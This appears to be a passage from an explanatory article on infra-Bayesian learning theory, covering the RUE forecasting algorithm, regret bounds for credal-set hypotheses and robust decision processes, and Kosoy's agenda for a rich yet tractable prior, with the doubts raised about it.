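In the example with repeated bits, suppose each outcome is a pair of bits and the market initially gives all four pairs probability 1/4. The closest member of the credal set gives 00 and 11 probability 1/2 each, and D² is 0.293. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.71 after 00 or 11, and by 0.29 after 01 or 10. Once the market rules out 01 and 10, D² is zero and the bettor stops betting, whatever the odds between 00 and 11. As with the specialist, the odd bits therefore never reduce its wealth.

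The market sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays at 1 whatever the outcome. With N hypotheses, each bettor starts with 1/(2N), so the bettor for a true hypothesis can multiply its wealth by at most 2N. This limits the forecasting error, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the values of D² for a true hypothesis sum to at most ln(2N/δ) over the whole sequence. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 19. As in the Bayesian case, the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

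Accuracy in this sense is not enough for choosing actions. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the learner overestimates its reward in every round. RUE therefore includes one more bettor, which gains whenever the reward is below the forecast.

To choose actions, Appel and Kosoy adapt an earlier algorithm, Estimations to Decisions. In each round it picks a probability distribution over actions that limits the worst possible shortfall under hypotheses close to the current forecast. Hypotheses farther from it count for less, because acting on a wrong forecast will reveal the error. The largest shortfall that remains for a class, when the typical distance is at most ε, is its decision-estimation coefficient dec(ε). If the total forecasting error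 is at most β and the total overestimate of reward at most α, with probability 1 − δ, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

If a class's coefficient dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^p for any p below 1. If dec(ε) shrinks like some power of ε and good forecasts are possible, the algorithm achieves regret of order T^p for some p below 1, though not always the smallest possible p. For example, when dec(ε) is of order √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

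They apply the theory to Kosoy's linear sets and to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In these processes, each action in each state has a credal set over next states and rewards. Yi Tian and colleagues had studied an equivalent problem, formulated as games. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Method | Regret | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
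| Linear credal sets | Kosoy's IUCB | Z²R√(WT)/s | not analysed |
| Linear credal sets | Appel and Kosoy | ZR√(WT)/s | not analysed |
| Robust decision process | Tian and colleagues | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | polynomial |
| Robust decision process | Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AT) | no efficient version |

The last two bounds are on different scales, because Appel and Kosoy limit the total reward of an episode to about 1. If we adjust for the resulting factor of H, their bound is smaller only beyond about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions.

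In the abstract they claim improved regret "except that we do not address computational efficiency", and in the introduction they state that the algorithm for decision processes is not efficient. In June 2025 they left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √T for these processes. Such an algorithm exists for a related game, but it has to observe the opponent's move, and a learner normally cannot see which distribution nature chose.

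### Which earlier techniques carry over

Like exponential weights, RUE uses multiplicative updates and has a logarithmic bound. It also has the same drawback of having to process all N hypotheses in every round. For each hypothesis, RUE must project the forecast onto a credal set, inside a convex optimisation over all outcomes.

Appel and Kosoy handle infinite classes with a finite cover, as earlier theory does. Because their hypotheses are sets of distributions, they can enlarge the credal sets of each representative hypothesis by a margin ε, so that a representative close to a true hypothesis is also true. For linear sets with ten parameters, R = s = 1 and ε = 0.001, the cover may need as many as 10^79 hypotheses. The total forecasting error over a million rounds is still at most about 380 with 99 percent probability, but no computer could store the bettors' wealth.

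Context tree weighting and the path algorithms can reduce such sums because a hypothesis's weight is a product of factors that depend only on its own forecasts. RUE's weights lack this property because μ and D² both depend on the market's forecast, which depends on every other hypothesis, so the sum does not split into independent parts in the same way. Specialists avoid this problem because they either make an ordinary forecast or copy the learner's. The fast algorithms for specialists therefore also work for credal sets whose constraints either fix the forecast completely or leave it unconstrained.

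Neither paper replaces the sum over hypotheses with sampling or an optimisation oracle. An oracle might help with choosing actions. The algorithm discards hypotheses based on their total past distance from the forecasts, and an optimiser could search for the hypothesis with the smallest total. But computing those distances still requires forecasts from the full market.

For robust decision processes, Appel and Kosoy simplify the class by replacing each hypothesis with a weaker one. The weaker hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each state and step, and a lower bound on the expected reward plus the value of the next state. It is true whenever the original is, and low regret against it implies low regret against the original. This makes the forecasting problem finite-dimensional, but solving it is still not fast.

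### A prior both rich and tractable

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets a goal that goes beyond these algorithms. Kosoy wants a prior that favors simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, and is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world. A nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis should be computable in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis's description and the history. There should also be a fast learning algorithm with a good regret bound for the whole prior.

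Existing priors meet only some of these conditions. Polynomial-time learning is possible for ordinary Markov decision processes with few states, if no action has irreversible effects. But a model of 100 objects with ten positions each has 10^100 states. When actions can be irreversible, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy proposes a language that can briefly describe enormous but structured environments, and lists several starting points for it.

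| Candidate | What is known | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional polytope decision processes, built by combining independent parts and nesting time scales | optimal policy in time polynomial in description length | regret bounds, a version with credal sets |
| String machines, automata built from diagrams | they can describe decision processes, and one version can express any Turing machine | which restrictions keep planning and learning fast |
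| Infra-Bayesian logic, with generalised credal sets in place of predicates | a first-order version is fully defined | a complete higher-order version, and whether the propositional version is easier than ordinary logic |
| Neural networks | no proof | whether training already approximates such a prior |

The only complexity estimate here that comes close to Kosoy's requirements is for the first candidate, and it covers planning with a known hypothesis, not learning. Some algorithms learn a finite automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its number of states, where a query either runs the automaton on a chosen input or requests a counterexample to the current guess. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend on the length of the automaton's description instead. An automaton that counts to 2^40 before starting again, for example, has a short description but about 10^12 states.

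Even unlimited computation would not make every simply described environment learnable. Suppose an agent must type a secret 40-bit password to receive any reward. The environment takes little more than 40 bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can succeed in 40 steps, but an agent that doesn't will need about 5 × 10^11 attempts on average. Regret therefore cannot always be polynomial in description length. Kosoy suggests counting such a password as unavoidable randomness instead of something the agent should learn, but a regret bound of this kind has not yet been proved.

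In a later comment on the agenda, Kosoy wrote that the search for such a language was "still very much open". She mentioned preliminary results on what she calls ambiguous online learning, in which the learner may give several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct only if one of the labels is right and none was predictably wrong. For the sequence with repeated bits, a learner could answer "0 or 1" for each odd bit and give a single label for each even one.

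### Doubts about the approach

A class of sets may contain no true hypothesis, just as a class of distributions may. A large enough set always contains the true distribution, but it guarantees very little. Kosoy addresses this with a generalised hypothesis whose guaranteed reward declines gradually with its distance from the truth. Learning a class of these is equivalent to agnostic learning of the original class, so the theory covers the agnostic setting, but this doesn't reduce the computation that agnostic learning requires.

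Planning for the worst case is also debatable, since the environment usually isn't working against the learner. Kosoy describes the imagined opponent as a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. She has conjectured that a few natural axioms uniquely determine the worst-case rule, and wrote that a proof would do much to settle whether it is the right choice.

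The agenda is meant to provide a mathematical foundation for aligning AI systems with human values, and its reviewers disagree about how much it can contribute. One thinks work on AI safety in the AIXI setting is overrated compared with automating alignment research. Another thinks such work is underrated and suggests that automated researchers might be most useful for solving the problems Kosoy has posed.
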